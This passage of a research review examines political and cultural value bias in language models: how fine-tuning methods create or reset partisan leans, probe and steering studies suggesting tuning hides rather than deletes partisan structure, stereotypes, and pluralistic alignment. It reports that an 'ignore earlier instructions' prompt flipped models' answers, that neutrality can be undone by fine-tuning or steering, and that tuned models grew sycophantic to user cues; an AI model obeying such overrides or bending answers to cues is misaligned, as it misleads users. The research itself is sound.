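Liu and colleagues next tried to remove political leanings that training had already produced. They used SFT to make eleven versions of Llama, which agreed with Democrats on from 0% to 99% of the covered questions, then trained each version further on every mixture.

A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data brought the models back to agreeing equally with both sides, whatever their starting preference. DPO on balanced data left them close to where they had started, and it removed an extreme lean only when a clear majority of the new data favoured the other side. When training included GRPO, some models did not return to balance with any mixture of data.

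The training objectives help explain the difference. SFT pulls the model towards the proportions in its examples. DPO keeps the model's starting ratio when the comparisons are evenly divided, and GRPO can't reward an answer that the model never produces. SFT is therefore the most dependable way to reset an existing bias, but it is also among the methods that most amplify an imbalance in the dataset.

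Two models can have the same agreement score but differ in how easily their answers change. In one test, Liu and colleagues scaled down the changes from the final training stage. Among models trained in two stages, this flipped 59% of answers in those that had moved from a Republican to a Democratic lean, but only 1% in those that had been Democratic throughout. An instruction in the prompt to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer flipped 39% of answers in Democratic models that had started out neutral and 14% in those that had leaned Democratic from the start.

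Value biases also spread to other models. Liu and colleagues had pairs of Llama models with opposite biases answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers. The smaller models' opinions differed in the same direction as those of the models that wrote the answers, and this happened with every test, including mathematics. A developer who trains a model on another model's answers could therefore pass on that model's values along with its skills.

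These experiments used majority answers from polls rather than the choices of live raters. Majority answers exaggerate the differences between groups, since Democrats and Republicans often gave similar spreads of answers even when their most common answers differed. The training sets also consisted of opinion questions, though amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in general tasks. The ordinary preference data that Bhatia and colleagues studied had only a small value gap, so commercial training may have smaller effects on any one topic.

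### Values from written principles

Written principles can replace some of the raters' judgements, but somebody still has to choose the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) states that it plays a crucial role in training Anthropic's models and directly shapes their behaviour. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. According to the legal website Lawfare, developers may use such texts to generate training data, guide a model's reasoning or score its answers. Anthropic reports that the effects of training on its constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning.

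Outsiders can at least read these principles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that stated principles make a model's values easier to audit and revise. It also notes that Anthropic's newer constitution favours judgement over strict rules. Relying on judgement makes the constitution more adaptable, but probably also leaves more room for values the model learned elsewhere. *Living constitutions* (2026) adds that the document has become less modular, so anyone who wants a version with different values must either keep most of it or revise it heavily.

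Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, argues that Anthropic's principles may reinforce a Western lean. The study gave Claude Sonnet 4 a set of 55 World Values Survey questions, chosen mainly because countries disagree about them. The model's answers correlated most strongly with those of Germany (0.86), the Netherlands and New Zealand. The United States came 14th (0.77), and Libya came last (0.28).

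On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, the model's answer lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. For example, it rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Any individual who answered 10 would also fall outside that range, since a country can average 10 only if every respondent answers 10. The model gave the same answer all five times on 40 of the 47 questions, so its answers resemble those of one person with firm views more than those of a population. The extreme scores are therefore as much evidence of uniform answers as of unusual values.

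Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for advice and added a sentence naming the country the user was writing from. A second copy of Claude placed each piece of advice on the survey's scale. Naming the country left the advice's position unchanged in 75% of cases, and 60% of the changes that did occur were towards that country's values. The model deferred to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5% of its answers. On gender and family, 80% of its answers gave a clear recommendation. A fuller description of the user's circumstances might have had more effect than one sentence.

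The causal argument is that the constitution's principles are worded as superlatives, such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory", so a model that applies them consistently should end up at the end of the scale. This is plausible, but the study didn't include a base model, a Claude model with a different constitution or a model from another company for comparison. It found nearly the same values in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and in Sonnet 4 without a system prompt. Neither check isolates the constitution's effect, because both models came from Anthropic and removing a prompt doesn't undo training. Pourdavood acknowledges that the pretraining data and human feedback may also have contributed. Anthropic released both models before it published the January 2026 constitution, so that version can't be the cause.

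Evidence from other models weakens the claim further. The OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested had no such constitution but showed a similar cultural lean. Zhang and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 closer to the human average than GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the opposite of what we would expect if constitutional training made models unusually extreme. The Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested kept its Western lean despite principles meant to broaden its views.

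A better test would change the constitution and keep the rest of the training the same. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an experiment that came close, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI. The researchers collected suggestions from about 1,000 people and reduced them to 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own. A model trained on these principles performed as well as the one trained on the original constitution and was less biased, which suggests that the choice of principles makes some difference. But all the participants were American, so the experiment can't show how far a constitution written by people in Egypt or Bangladesh would shift a model's cultural lean.

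## Is the bias removed from inside the model?

A model that gives balanced answers may have lost the leanings of its base version, or it may only have stopped expressing them. The two can look the same in conversation, so researchers tell them apart by examining the numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt.

### Probes, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers. Each of its lists has 4,096 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. If the points for Republican texts tend to lie further along some line through that space than the points for Democratic texts, the model has a partisan direction.

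A linear probe is a tool for finding such a direction. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, explains, researchers pick a layer, record the activations for many labelled texts and train an ordinary linear classifier to predict the labels. The classifier learns one weight for each number. A new text's score is then

$$s=h\cdot\hat\omega=\sum_{i=1}^{4096}h_i\,\hat\omega_i$$

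where $h$ is the list of activations and $\hat\omega$ is the list of weights, which defines the direction. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

One direction can mix several things, such as topic, tone and party. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that helps separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most.

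A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) warns that a probe's accuracy means little without a strong baseline. Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests beat a classifier given only the words of the prompt by at least 0.15 AUC on one set of prompts, but by as little as 0.03 on another. A stronger test is steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations while the model generates text and check whether the text changes.

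### A partisan direction before and after training

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to look for a partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the tuned version of the model. At layer 18, a probe separated Republicans' tweets from Democrats' with an AUC of 0.945. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the activations hold more partisan information than the model's answers show.

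In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam used the same direction to compare the tuned model with its base version. Both received 84 sentence openings about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| Measure at layer 18 | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Range of partisan scores | −0.50 to 1.25 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Features active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |
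| Five policy features | Active on a few prompts | Never active |

The generated text also changed after tuning. The base model continued "The Heritage Foundation promotes" as if the Foundation had written it, while the tuned model described the Foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions. Their advice about steak, however, was much the same.

The policy features came from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features, of which 64 could be active at once. For each of the features that best predicted party, Tam read the thirty tweets that activated it most, and judged that five of these features had recognisable political content. One responded to attacks on the Biden administration, and another to progressive advocacy. They were imprecise even in the base model. A feature for social justice advocacy was active on the abortion prompt, but also on prompts about healthy breakfasts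 and buying a car. In the tuned model, none of the five was active on any of the 84 prompts.

Tam then steered both models by adding single features at layer 18. Given the opening "DEI programs in the federal government are", the anti-Biden feature made the base model call the programs "a joke", and the progressive feature made it call them "a moral imperative". The tuned model gave a bland description of the programs with either feature. Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection between the partisan structure and the model's writing, but left the structure in place.

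### Disconnected or deleted?

The probe learned its direction from the tuned model, so, as Tam acknowledges, the base model's scores can't be read as partisan. The smaller spread shows that the tuned model's activations varied less along that direction, but it doesn't measure how far the model's political leaning moved.

Even the tuned model's scores are hard to interpret. Its answers were balanced, but their scores averaged 0.169, further to the Republican side than the average Republican tweet (0.080). Tam attributes about two-thirds of that 0.169 to a constant in the autoencoder. More than half of the rest comes from a feature for formal, list-like writing, which was more common in Republicans' tweets, so the direction evidently picks up style as well as politics.

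The format of the prompts may also matter. In *The Neutral Mask*, the tuned model responded to "Medicare for All would" with a new sentence describing the proposal, as a chatbot would. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, where Tam altered its activations, the same model continued the sentence. If the 84 prompts were in a chat format, each would have ended with the same marker. Activations read at that marker would resemble one another whatever the subject, which could partly explain the narrower spread and the fall in the number of features.

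Part of the steering evidence is true by definition. Tam points out that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, and takes this to mean that the tuned model's representations still respond. But adding a multiple $\alpha$ of a feature $\hat d$ always changes the score by a fixed amount:

$$(h+\alpha\hat d)\cdot\hat\omega=h\cdot\hat\omega+\alpha\,(\hat d\cdot\hat\omega)$$

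This would hold for any model, even one with no partisan structure. The informative result is that the same push changed the base model's text but not the tuned model's.

The tweets are better evidence against deletion. The five policy features did not activate on the 84 prompts, but Tam had found them in the tuned model, where partisan tweets activated them strongly.

Training seems to have weakened the connection between the partisan direction and the model's writing rather than cut it. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, pushing the tuned model along single features did not change what it wrote, but pushing it along the whole partisan direction did. The model described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" after a push to the left and as "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right.

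A partisan direction is also different from a partisan bias. Tam defines the direction as whatever separates the two parties' tweets. A model needs that information to summarise a debate fairly or to draft a speech for either side. The direction can push answers either way, so it doesn't show which way they lean by default. Tam's experiments therefore show that the tuned model kept the means of producing partisan text, but not that it has a hidden preference for one party.

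### Do other models follow the pattern?

Tam studied one small model, which Meta had trained with DPO, but some of the conclusion does seem to hold more widely. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) reports that left-wing, centrist and right-wing texts fall roughly in order along one direction in both Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In every base model, they found directions for all five moral themes they looked for (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). These directions therefore come from pretraining, which makes it more likely that Llama's base model had a partisan direction as well.

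Tuning affected the moral directions differently in different models. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly steering along these directions changed a model's answers to a moral questionnaire. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam studied, the effect more than tripled after tuning, from 0.41 to 1.42. In the Qwen models, it fell to between a quarter and a half of what it had been. If training generally disconnected values from output, Llama's answers should have become harder to steer.

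One result fits Tam's account better. Yu and colleagues asked the models to place themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative, while pushing them towards care and away from authority. This moved three Qwen2.5 base models to the left but had no measurable effect on their tuned versions. Yu and colleagues suggest that RLHF suppresses explicit statements about a model's own politics. The evidence comes from a single question, and neither version of the Llama models moved in the expected direction. Still, the result raises the possibility that training disconnects the topics developers have singled out, such as party politics, and leaves other values connected.

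Training can make a model's answers reflect information it already holds, or stop them from reflecting it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models could judge if negated statements about geography were true. In the base version of Apertus, an open model, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the model itself tended to call true statements false and false ones true. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers were perfect too. In a second task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made answers worse on average, although probes on the text itself worked almost equally well before and after. Where Laubrock could follow the stages of training, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning. Unlike most questions of value, these tasks have correct answers, but they show that a model's answers can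 change a great deal while the information behind them stays largely the same.

Research on other subjects suggests the same. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that post-training kept the base model's representations of facts and added new ones. According to *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), the direction for valence (roughly, good versus bad) in OLMo 2 32B hardly changed after pretraining, but DPO made the model's choices depend on it more.

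Post-training can also strengthen a bias that was barely present before. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a user's remark that the answer must be C. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched from a correct answer to the cued one 11 times, and the tuned version did so about 5,950 times. In four of the five model families, the base models' activations contained only a weak signal of this tendency, and the signal was three to five times stronger after tuning. The exception was Qwen 2.5, whose base model already followed the cues.

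### Stereotypes keep their place

In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied stereotypes, which are easier to trace than opinions because a single word can express one. They compared the probabilities that models gave to pairs of sentences, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". Across more than 780 saved copies of models, the preference for stereotypes appeared early and then changed little overall. In OLMo 2 1B, it rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining.

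To find where the preference arises, the researchers added random noise to the word for the group ("Italy"), which weakened the preference. They then restored the original activations at one place in the network at a time and measured how much of the loss this recovered:

$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{L_{\text{restored}}-L_{\text{noisy}}}{L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{noisy}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and its opposite, and NIE is the normalised indirect effect. An NIE of 1 means that restoring the activations at that one place recovered the whole loss. For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B, restoring the group word's activations at the first layer recovered 70% of the loss before post-training and 69% after.

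Yahia and colleagues repeated this for gender, race and profession in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The places that mattered were largely the same before and after post-training. Activations copied from a base model into its tuned version, or the other way round, worked about as well as the model's own. Gender stereotypes were the strongest in all three models, followed by profession and race, and post-training kept that order. It changed the strength of the preferences as follows:

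| Model | Gender | Profession | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | +14.1% | −2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | +9.7% | −4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −8.9% | −1.8% |

Only three of the nine changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three were increases (gender and profession in OLMo 2, and profession in Qwen2.5).

This study fills some of the gaps in Tam's by covering three model families and copying activations in both directions between base and tuned versions, but it has gaps of its own. The traced models are tiny, and post-training barely altered some of them. Qwen2.5's weights were almost identical before and after, so its internal processing probably didn't change much. The noise also removed only part of the preference (about 40% for gender in OLMo 2), and the tracing can locate only that part. Finally, the study scored ready-made sentences instead of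 answers to users. A tuned model could still assign the stereotyped sentence a higher probability but never write it in a conversation, much as the covert bias in dialect tests survived training that improved models' overt statements.

### How durable are neutral answers?

Tam connects the partisan result to earlier studies of toxicity and safety. Those studies found that preference training bypassed a model's ability to write toxic text instead of removing it, and that safety training mainly changed the first few words of an answer. If the same is true of political neutrality, a model could give balanced answers reliably in ordinary use, and its neutrality could still be easy to undo.

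Further training can undo them. Laubrock added 2,000 labelled examples of human and AI news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's judgements improved on newspaper and textbook passages but reversed on chat messages, while the results of probes on the texts changed little. A small amount of data can therefore change how a model uses information it already has. Liu, Xu and colleagues likewise found that recently reversed political leans are easy to flip back.

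Steering is another way, but it requires access to the model's activations. Anyone can steer an open model like Llama, but users of a closed chatbot normally can't. Tam suggests that a long conversation could have a similar effect if signs of the user's politics build up in the activations until they bias the answers. This is plausible, but Tam's experiments changed the activations directly and did not test conversations. A developer could test this by asking the same political question after small talk and after remarks that reveal the user's party.

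Deleting the partisan direction does not guarantee neutral answers. When Tam removed it from the tuned model's activations at layer 18, the model described Bernie Sanders in plain biographical terms. But it still gave a right-leaning answer that Medicare for All would be "a step back for patient care" and a left-leaning answer that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that other directions may carry some of the partisan content, or that later layers may restore it.

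## What would count as removing the bias, and what has reduced it?

A developer who wants to remove a model's lean towards the job abroad has to decide what the model should do instead. It could recommend going and staying as often as people would, or give each user the advice usual in their culture. It could also set out the case for each choice and recommend neither. A model that meets one of these targets can still look biased when judged by another.

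Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three such targets. A model is distributionally pluralistic for a population if it is as likely to give each answer as that population is. It is steerably pluralistic if it faithfully reflects a culture, value or school of thought when asked to. It is Overton pluralistic if it presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. Developers can narrow the range further, for example with safety rules.

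Even-handedness, which requires treating opposing sides alike, is a separate target from Overton pluralism, because an Overton pluralistic answer could give one view a paragraph and another a sentence. Developers can also hold a model to universal norms, such as human rights, whatever the people around the user think.

| Target | What the model would do about the job abroad | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
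| Match a population | Recommend each choice as often as that population would | Someone has to choose the population, and the model repeats popular views even if they are harmful |
| Adapt to the user's culture | Lean towards staying for some users and going for others | The user may not share the majority's view |
| Present the reasonable range | Give the reasons for going, for staying and for any compromise | Someone has to decide what is reasonable |
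| Stay even-handed | Argue equally well for both choices | Equal treatment can make a weak position look strong |
| Hold to universal norms | Respect the rights of the user and the parents | Such norms rarely settle everyday choices |

### Why one model can't meet every target

Suppose everyone in one group answers yes to a question and everyone in another answers no. A model that says yes with probability $p$ has an OpinionQA score of $p$ for the first group and $1-p$ for the second. The two scores add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

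Real groups overlap, which loosens the limit but doesn't remove it. If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two groups' answers to a question with $N$ ordered options, a model's scores $A_1$ and $A_2$ obey

$$A_1+A_2\;\le\;2-\frac{W_1(D_1,D_2)}{N-1}$$

This holds because turning one group's answers into the model's, and then into the other group's, takes at least as much movement as turning them directly into the other group's.

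The limit can be severe. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) uses a World Values Survey question on how important God is in the respondent's life, rated from 1 to 10. The average answer is 2.8 in China and 6.7 in the United States. The Wasserstein distance between two groups' answers is at least the gap between their averages, which here is 3.9 out of a possible 9 steps, or 0.43. If a model has one fixed set of answers, its mismatches with the two countries must therefore add up to at least 0.43. Training can change how much of the mismatch falls on each country, but it can't bring the total below that minimum.

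If a model has information about which country it is answering for, it can avoid this limit by giving different answers for different countries. This is the main advantage of adapting to the user, but it only helps if the information is right and the model uses it well.

Matching a population also conflicts with presenting a range of views, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. If 95% of a population would stay with their parents, a matched model recommends leaving in one conversation out of twenty, regardless of the user's circumstances. An Overton pluralistic model would mention both choices every time. The matched model would be useful for simulating a survey, but a user who was advised to leave might reasonably call the advice arbitrary.

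Sorensen and colleagues also found that post-training usually moves models away from the distributional target. They compared base and tuned models using the Jensen–Shannon distance, where 0 is a perfect match. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance to Japanese opinion rose from 0.33 to 0.51 after tuning, and the distance to American opinion from 0.36 to 0.52. Base models can score well just by spreading their answers evenly, so the rise is better evidence of lost variety than of lost knowledge about Japan.

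### Is some of the lean right?

A developer may want a model to depart from public opinion. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model matched to a population will repeat a harmful view in proportion to its popularity. If most people in a country wanted to deny a minority equal treatment, a model that reproduced their view would be representative, but few developers would call it a success. The Oversight Board reasoned similarly when it used international human rights law instead of local law to judge refusals to criticise rulers.

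The tolerance that models express may be partly intended. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025) found that ten models from American, European and Chinese developers rated homosexuality as highly justifiable in most settings, although national averages differ widely. This is a value bias when compared with the views of populations that disagree, but it may be correct under a principle of equal treatment.

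But that defence relies on a norm about rights, which doesn't settle the survey question, because someone can think homosexuality morally wrong and still support equal rights for gay people. The norm has even less bearing on whether to move abroad or how much leisure matters, so the individualist lean in career advice needs a separate defence.

The few companies that train the most widely used models also choose the norms, and they could describe their own preferences as universal. But developers did not choose every lean their models have. Anthropic gave the model that Durmus and colleagues tested principles meant to broaden its outlook, and its answers still matched those of mostly Western populations. Nobody can defend a lean as intended if the developer was trying to remove it. A developer can best defend a lean as intended if it wrote the lean down in advance and gave a reason that covers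 the questions on which the model leans.

### Telling the model who is asking

The easiest way to adapt a model is to describe the user in the prompt. Tao and colleagues found that naming a country improved the match for most countries and worsened it for others. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté compared naming a culture in the prompt with writing the prompt in that culture's language. They asked 63 survey questions in 11 languages and collected 332,640 answers.

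Changing the prompt's language altered the models' answers about as much as naming a culture in an English prompt did, but naming the culture brought the answers closer to those of real people. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. The models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan with every kind of prompt.

The models often adapted too little on the moral questions that divide countries most. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté measured how much the average answer varied between countries, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. On homosexuality, the figure was 0.59 for people, 0.10 for the models when only the language changed, and 0.29 for the models when an English prompt named the culture. On abortion, the figures were 0.45, 0.07 and 0.18.

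At other times, the models gave stereotyped answers. When asked to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, Gemini described leading bicycle tours past cheese factories, windmills and tulip fields. Several of Llama's answers as a Russian began with "Comrade". The researchers noticed these replies in passing and did not count them, so it is unclear how common they were.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of a request affects how closely a model's answers match local opinion. Four models answered 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of language and country. One prompt used the local language and named no country. The others stated where the user came from, asked the model to answer as someone from that country, or asked it to predict such a person's answer. The table shows how much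 closer the answers to each prompt were to local opinion than the model's default answers in English, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Local language only | User's country stated | Answer as a local | Predict a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.007 | +0.031 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.038 | +0.059 | +0.075 |
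| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | +0.020 | +0.034 |

GPT-5.4 started at an average distance of 0.343, so the best prompt removed about a fifth of it. Part of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because each model gave one answer per question and a single answer can't match a divided public. Gemini's best result is less reliable than GPT-5.4's because Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4.

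The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, where outsiders are most likely to know how countries differ. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

Stating the user's country comes closest to ordinary use, but in three of the four models it helped much less than asking for a prediction. The prompt did not ask the model to adapt, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should have. Still, the results suggest that these models contain more information about a country's opinions than they use when someone from that country asks them a question. For example, a model could correctly predict that most Jordanians would stay near their parents and still advise a Jordanian user to move away.

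Prompts that name a culture also had uneven results in other studies. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025), seven of eight models moved closer to the culture named in the prompt, but the models had trouble with Japan and China, even though two of the models came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) describes prompts that include a person's values. These details improved predictions for every country on average, but one of them, an index of how far people put self-expression above material security, helped with Japan and Sweden and made predictions worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

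Developers with access to a model's activations can steer its values by changing those activations. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) steered three open models towards four cultures and tested them on everyday dilemmas. The models largely kept their general abilities, but moving them along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map also moved them along the other. Prompts had the same side effect. The two axes are correlated in human survey data too, so moving along both may help a model portray a whole country, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to correct a single bias.

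Even a model that represented a country's values perfectly would often be wrong about an individual user. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite Hu and Collier's finding that characteristics such as age, gender and education explained less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. A user who is thinking of leaving their country, for example, may already disagree with the majority there.

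### Training on a culture's own data

Training can make a change last without a special prompt, but it needs data from the culture concerned. One unexpected source is word associations, which Liu and colleagues used in *ALIGN*. Given the word "red", Americans tend to think of danger or anger, while Chinese people tend to think of happiness or luck. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on large collections of such responses, then tested the models on the World Values Survey.

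One test used the 50 survey questions on which Americans and Chinese people differ most, asked in Chinese. After supervised fine-tuning on Chinese associations, Qwen's answers were closer to Chinese than to American opinion on 25 of them, up from 13. For Llama, the number rose from 20 to 24. The training data contained no survey questions, so this is good evidence that the gains carried over to unseen questions.

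Some of the new answers were very close to those of Chinese respondents. The probability that Qwen would choose freedom over equality fell from 83% to 33%, and 34% of respondents had chosen freedom. Other answers were exaggerated. Qwen gave a probability of 67% to the answer that ordinary people "frequently" have to bribe local officials, compared with 36% of respondents who chose it.

The method could also backfire. Supervised fine-tuning on American associations increased Llama's distance from American opinion from 0.324 to 0.392, while reinforcement learning on the same kind of data reduced it to 0.288. Liu and colleagues did not test free-form advice or cultures outside the training data. They warn that cultural training can reinforce stereotypes and recommend a separate set of added weights for each culture, used only where that culture is relevant.

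CultureSPA, a method by Xu, Leng and colleagues, needs almost no outside data. The researchers had Llama 3 8B generate roughly 13,000 questions modelled on the World Values Survey and answer them first with no culture named, then as someone from each of 18 countries. They then trained the model on the answers that changed. Its average match rose from 66.22 to 67.29 out of 100, or to 69.11 with more elaborate prompts. Its mathematics score fell slightly, from 79.3 to 77.9, and its general knowledge was unaffected.

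Those gains are small, and they were measured on English multiple-choice questions scored against each country's most popular answer. The training questions were also patterned on the test questions. Using a model's own idea of a country as training data carries a more serious risk, because the model being trained would learn any caricature in that idea. Xu and colleagues assume that the answers that change are the most representative of a culture, but stereotyped answers would change too.

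In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning. They took 62 World Values Survey questions on which countries disagree and turned each country's dominant answer into a short statement of a norm. During training, GPT-4o-mini compared the model's answers with the relevant norms. An answer earned +1 for supporting a norm, −1 for contradicting one and 0 for being unrelated or evasive. The table compares the original model with two versions trained for all nine countries, using averages of the published results.

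| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | CultureRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the World Values Survey (higher is better) | 72.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Distance on Hofstede's questionnaire (lower is better) | 246 | 135 | 118 |
| Content moderation in nine languages (higher is better) | 41.2 | 42.1 | 48.2 |

The norms came from the same survey as the first test, so Hofstede's questionnaire is the better evidence about unseen questions. Results on the moderation test, in which models detect content such as hate speech, suggest that some of the benefit carried over to other languages and to a different task. But the score on the test for Bangladesh fell from 45.6 to 43.6.

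Zhao and colleagues also tested free-form answers to 100 questions from PRISM. GPT-4o compared CultureRL's answers with those of the fine-tuned models and preferred CultureRL's for most of the nine countries. GPT-4o was given the national norms, so it judged how well the answers fitted the dominant view, not whether they were good advice.

In one question, similar to the dilemma about the job abroad, a user asks whether someone who has cut off their family should still pay if a relative goes into a care home. The CultureRL model trained for Iraq answered yes, because family responsibility is fundamental in Iraqi culture. The fine-tuned model responded that the user might feel conflicted and listed things to consider. Zhao and colleagues present CultureRL's answer as the better one, which it is if the goal is to match the majority, but it is worse at presenting the range of reasonable views.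 The person asking has presumably already broken with that majority. The reward makes an answer like CultureRL's likely, because contradicting the dominant norm loses a point and avoiding taking sides gains nothing.

### When one group's gain is another's loss

Researchers reported gains for the targeted cultures in most of these experiments. Czolgowski and Iyasele also measured the effects on other groups. They described 63 kinds of people from China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, and asked models how important God would be to each. The five groups that Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, portrayed worst were all American. The researchers then trained Bielik on 1,180 of these five groups' most common answers to survey questions that weren't about religion.

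The training reduced Bielik's mismatch with the five groups by an average of 16.8% on the question about God, which was not in the training data. It also improved the match for Slovaks, whose answers are similar to Americans', by 10.4%. But it increased the mismatch with Chinese people by an average of 50.2%. After the training, the five groups that Bielik portrayed worst were all groups of older Chinese people.

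The prompts named each person's country, so Bielik could have avoided this result by answering differently for each country, despite the conflict between populations. The training seems to have taught it to give God more importance whoever it was portraying. A test on all 58 untargeted groups together found no significant change, because the gains for Slovaks offset much of the loss for Chinese people.

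A developer could truthfully report that Bielik became more biased or less biased, depending on how they combined the results for different groups. Calculations from the published figures show that its average mismatch rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245, and its mismatch with the worst-served group rose from 0.365 to 0.439. But the gap between the best- and worst-served countries halved, from about 0.12 to 0.06.

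The same method failed on Qwen3 4B. After the researchers trained the model on the answers of five Chinese groups, its mismatch with them grew by an average of 13.9%, though the change wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment used only one question, about religion, so the exact numbers may not apply to advice about careers or parents. But in tests of that advice too, an average over many groups can hide a large loss for one of them.

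### Several views in one answer

A model that presents a range of views doesn't have to guess the user's culture. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), some researchers think ordinary preference training is compatible with this approach, because long conversational answers typically include a few perspectives. Sorensen and colleagues are less confident, since people tend to prefer assertive answers and may reward a model for picking a side.

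Some researchers therefore train models directly to present a range of views. An earlier method, Modular Pluralism, combined a general model with several models that each represented a community and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces these with one small model trained through RLHF to present several reasonable views itself.

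This approach suits free-form answers, but they can still favor one side. A model might mention both choices but always put the job first, or give it the more vivid arguments. It might also list every view fairly and then recommend the job when the user asks, "But what would you do?" A test of this approach would need to check the order and length of the arguments and the answer to that follow-up question.

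A model's answer could also include how many people hold each view, which Sorensen and colleagues suggest as a guard against false balance. Models may be better at this than at matching opinion through their own choices. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which models described a group's spread of opinion more accurately than they reproduced it in repeated answers.

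### Whose preferences should count?

Developers can also broaden the group of people who shape a model. Anthropic did this in Collective Constitutional AI, its experiment with principles from the public. Czolgowski and Iyasele report that the resulting model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of stereotyping, while its score on a test of general knowledge stayed within 0.1% of the original's. However, the BBQ results provide little evidence about whether the model's advice became more representative.

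Recruiting more varied raters doesn't help much if training then pools their choices into one score per answer. Sorensen and colleagues propose keeping the raters apart. Under their approach, developers estimate how much each person or group values an answer, then combine the estimates with an openly chosen formula. One family of formulas is

$$w_\alpha=\left[\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

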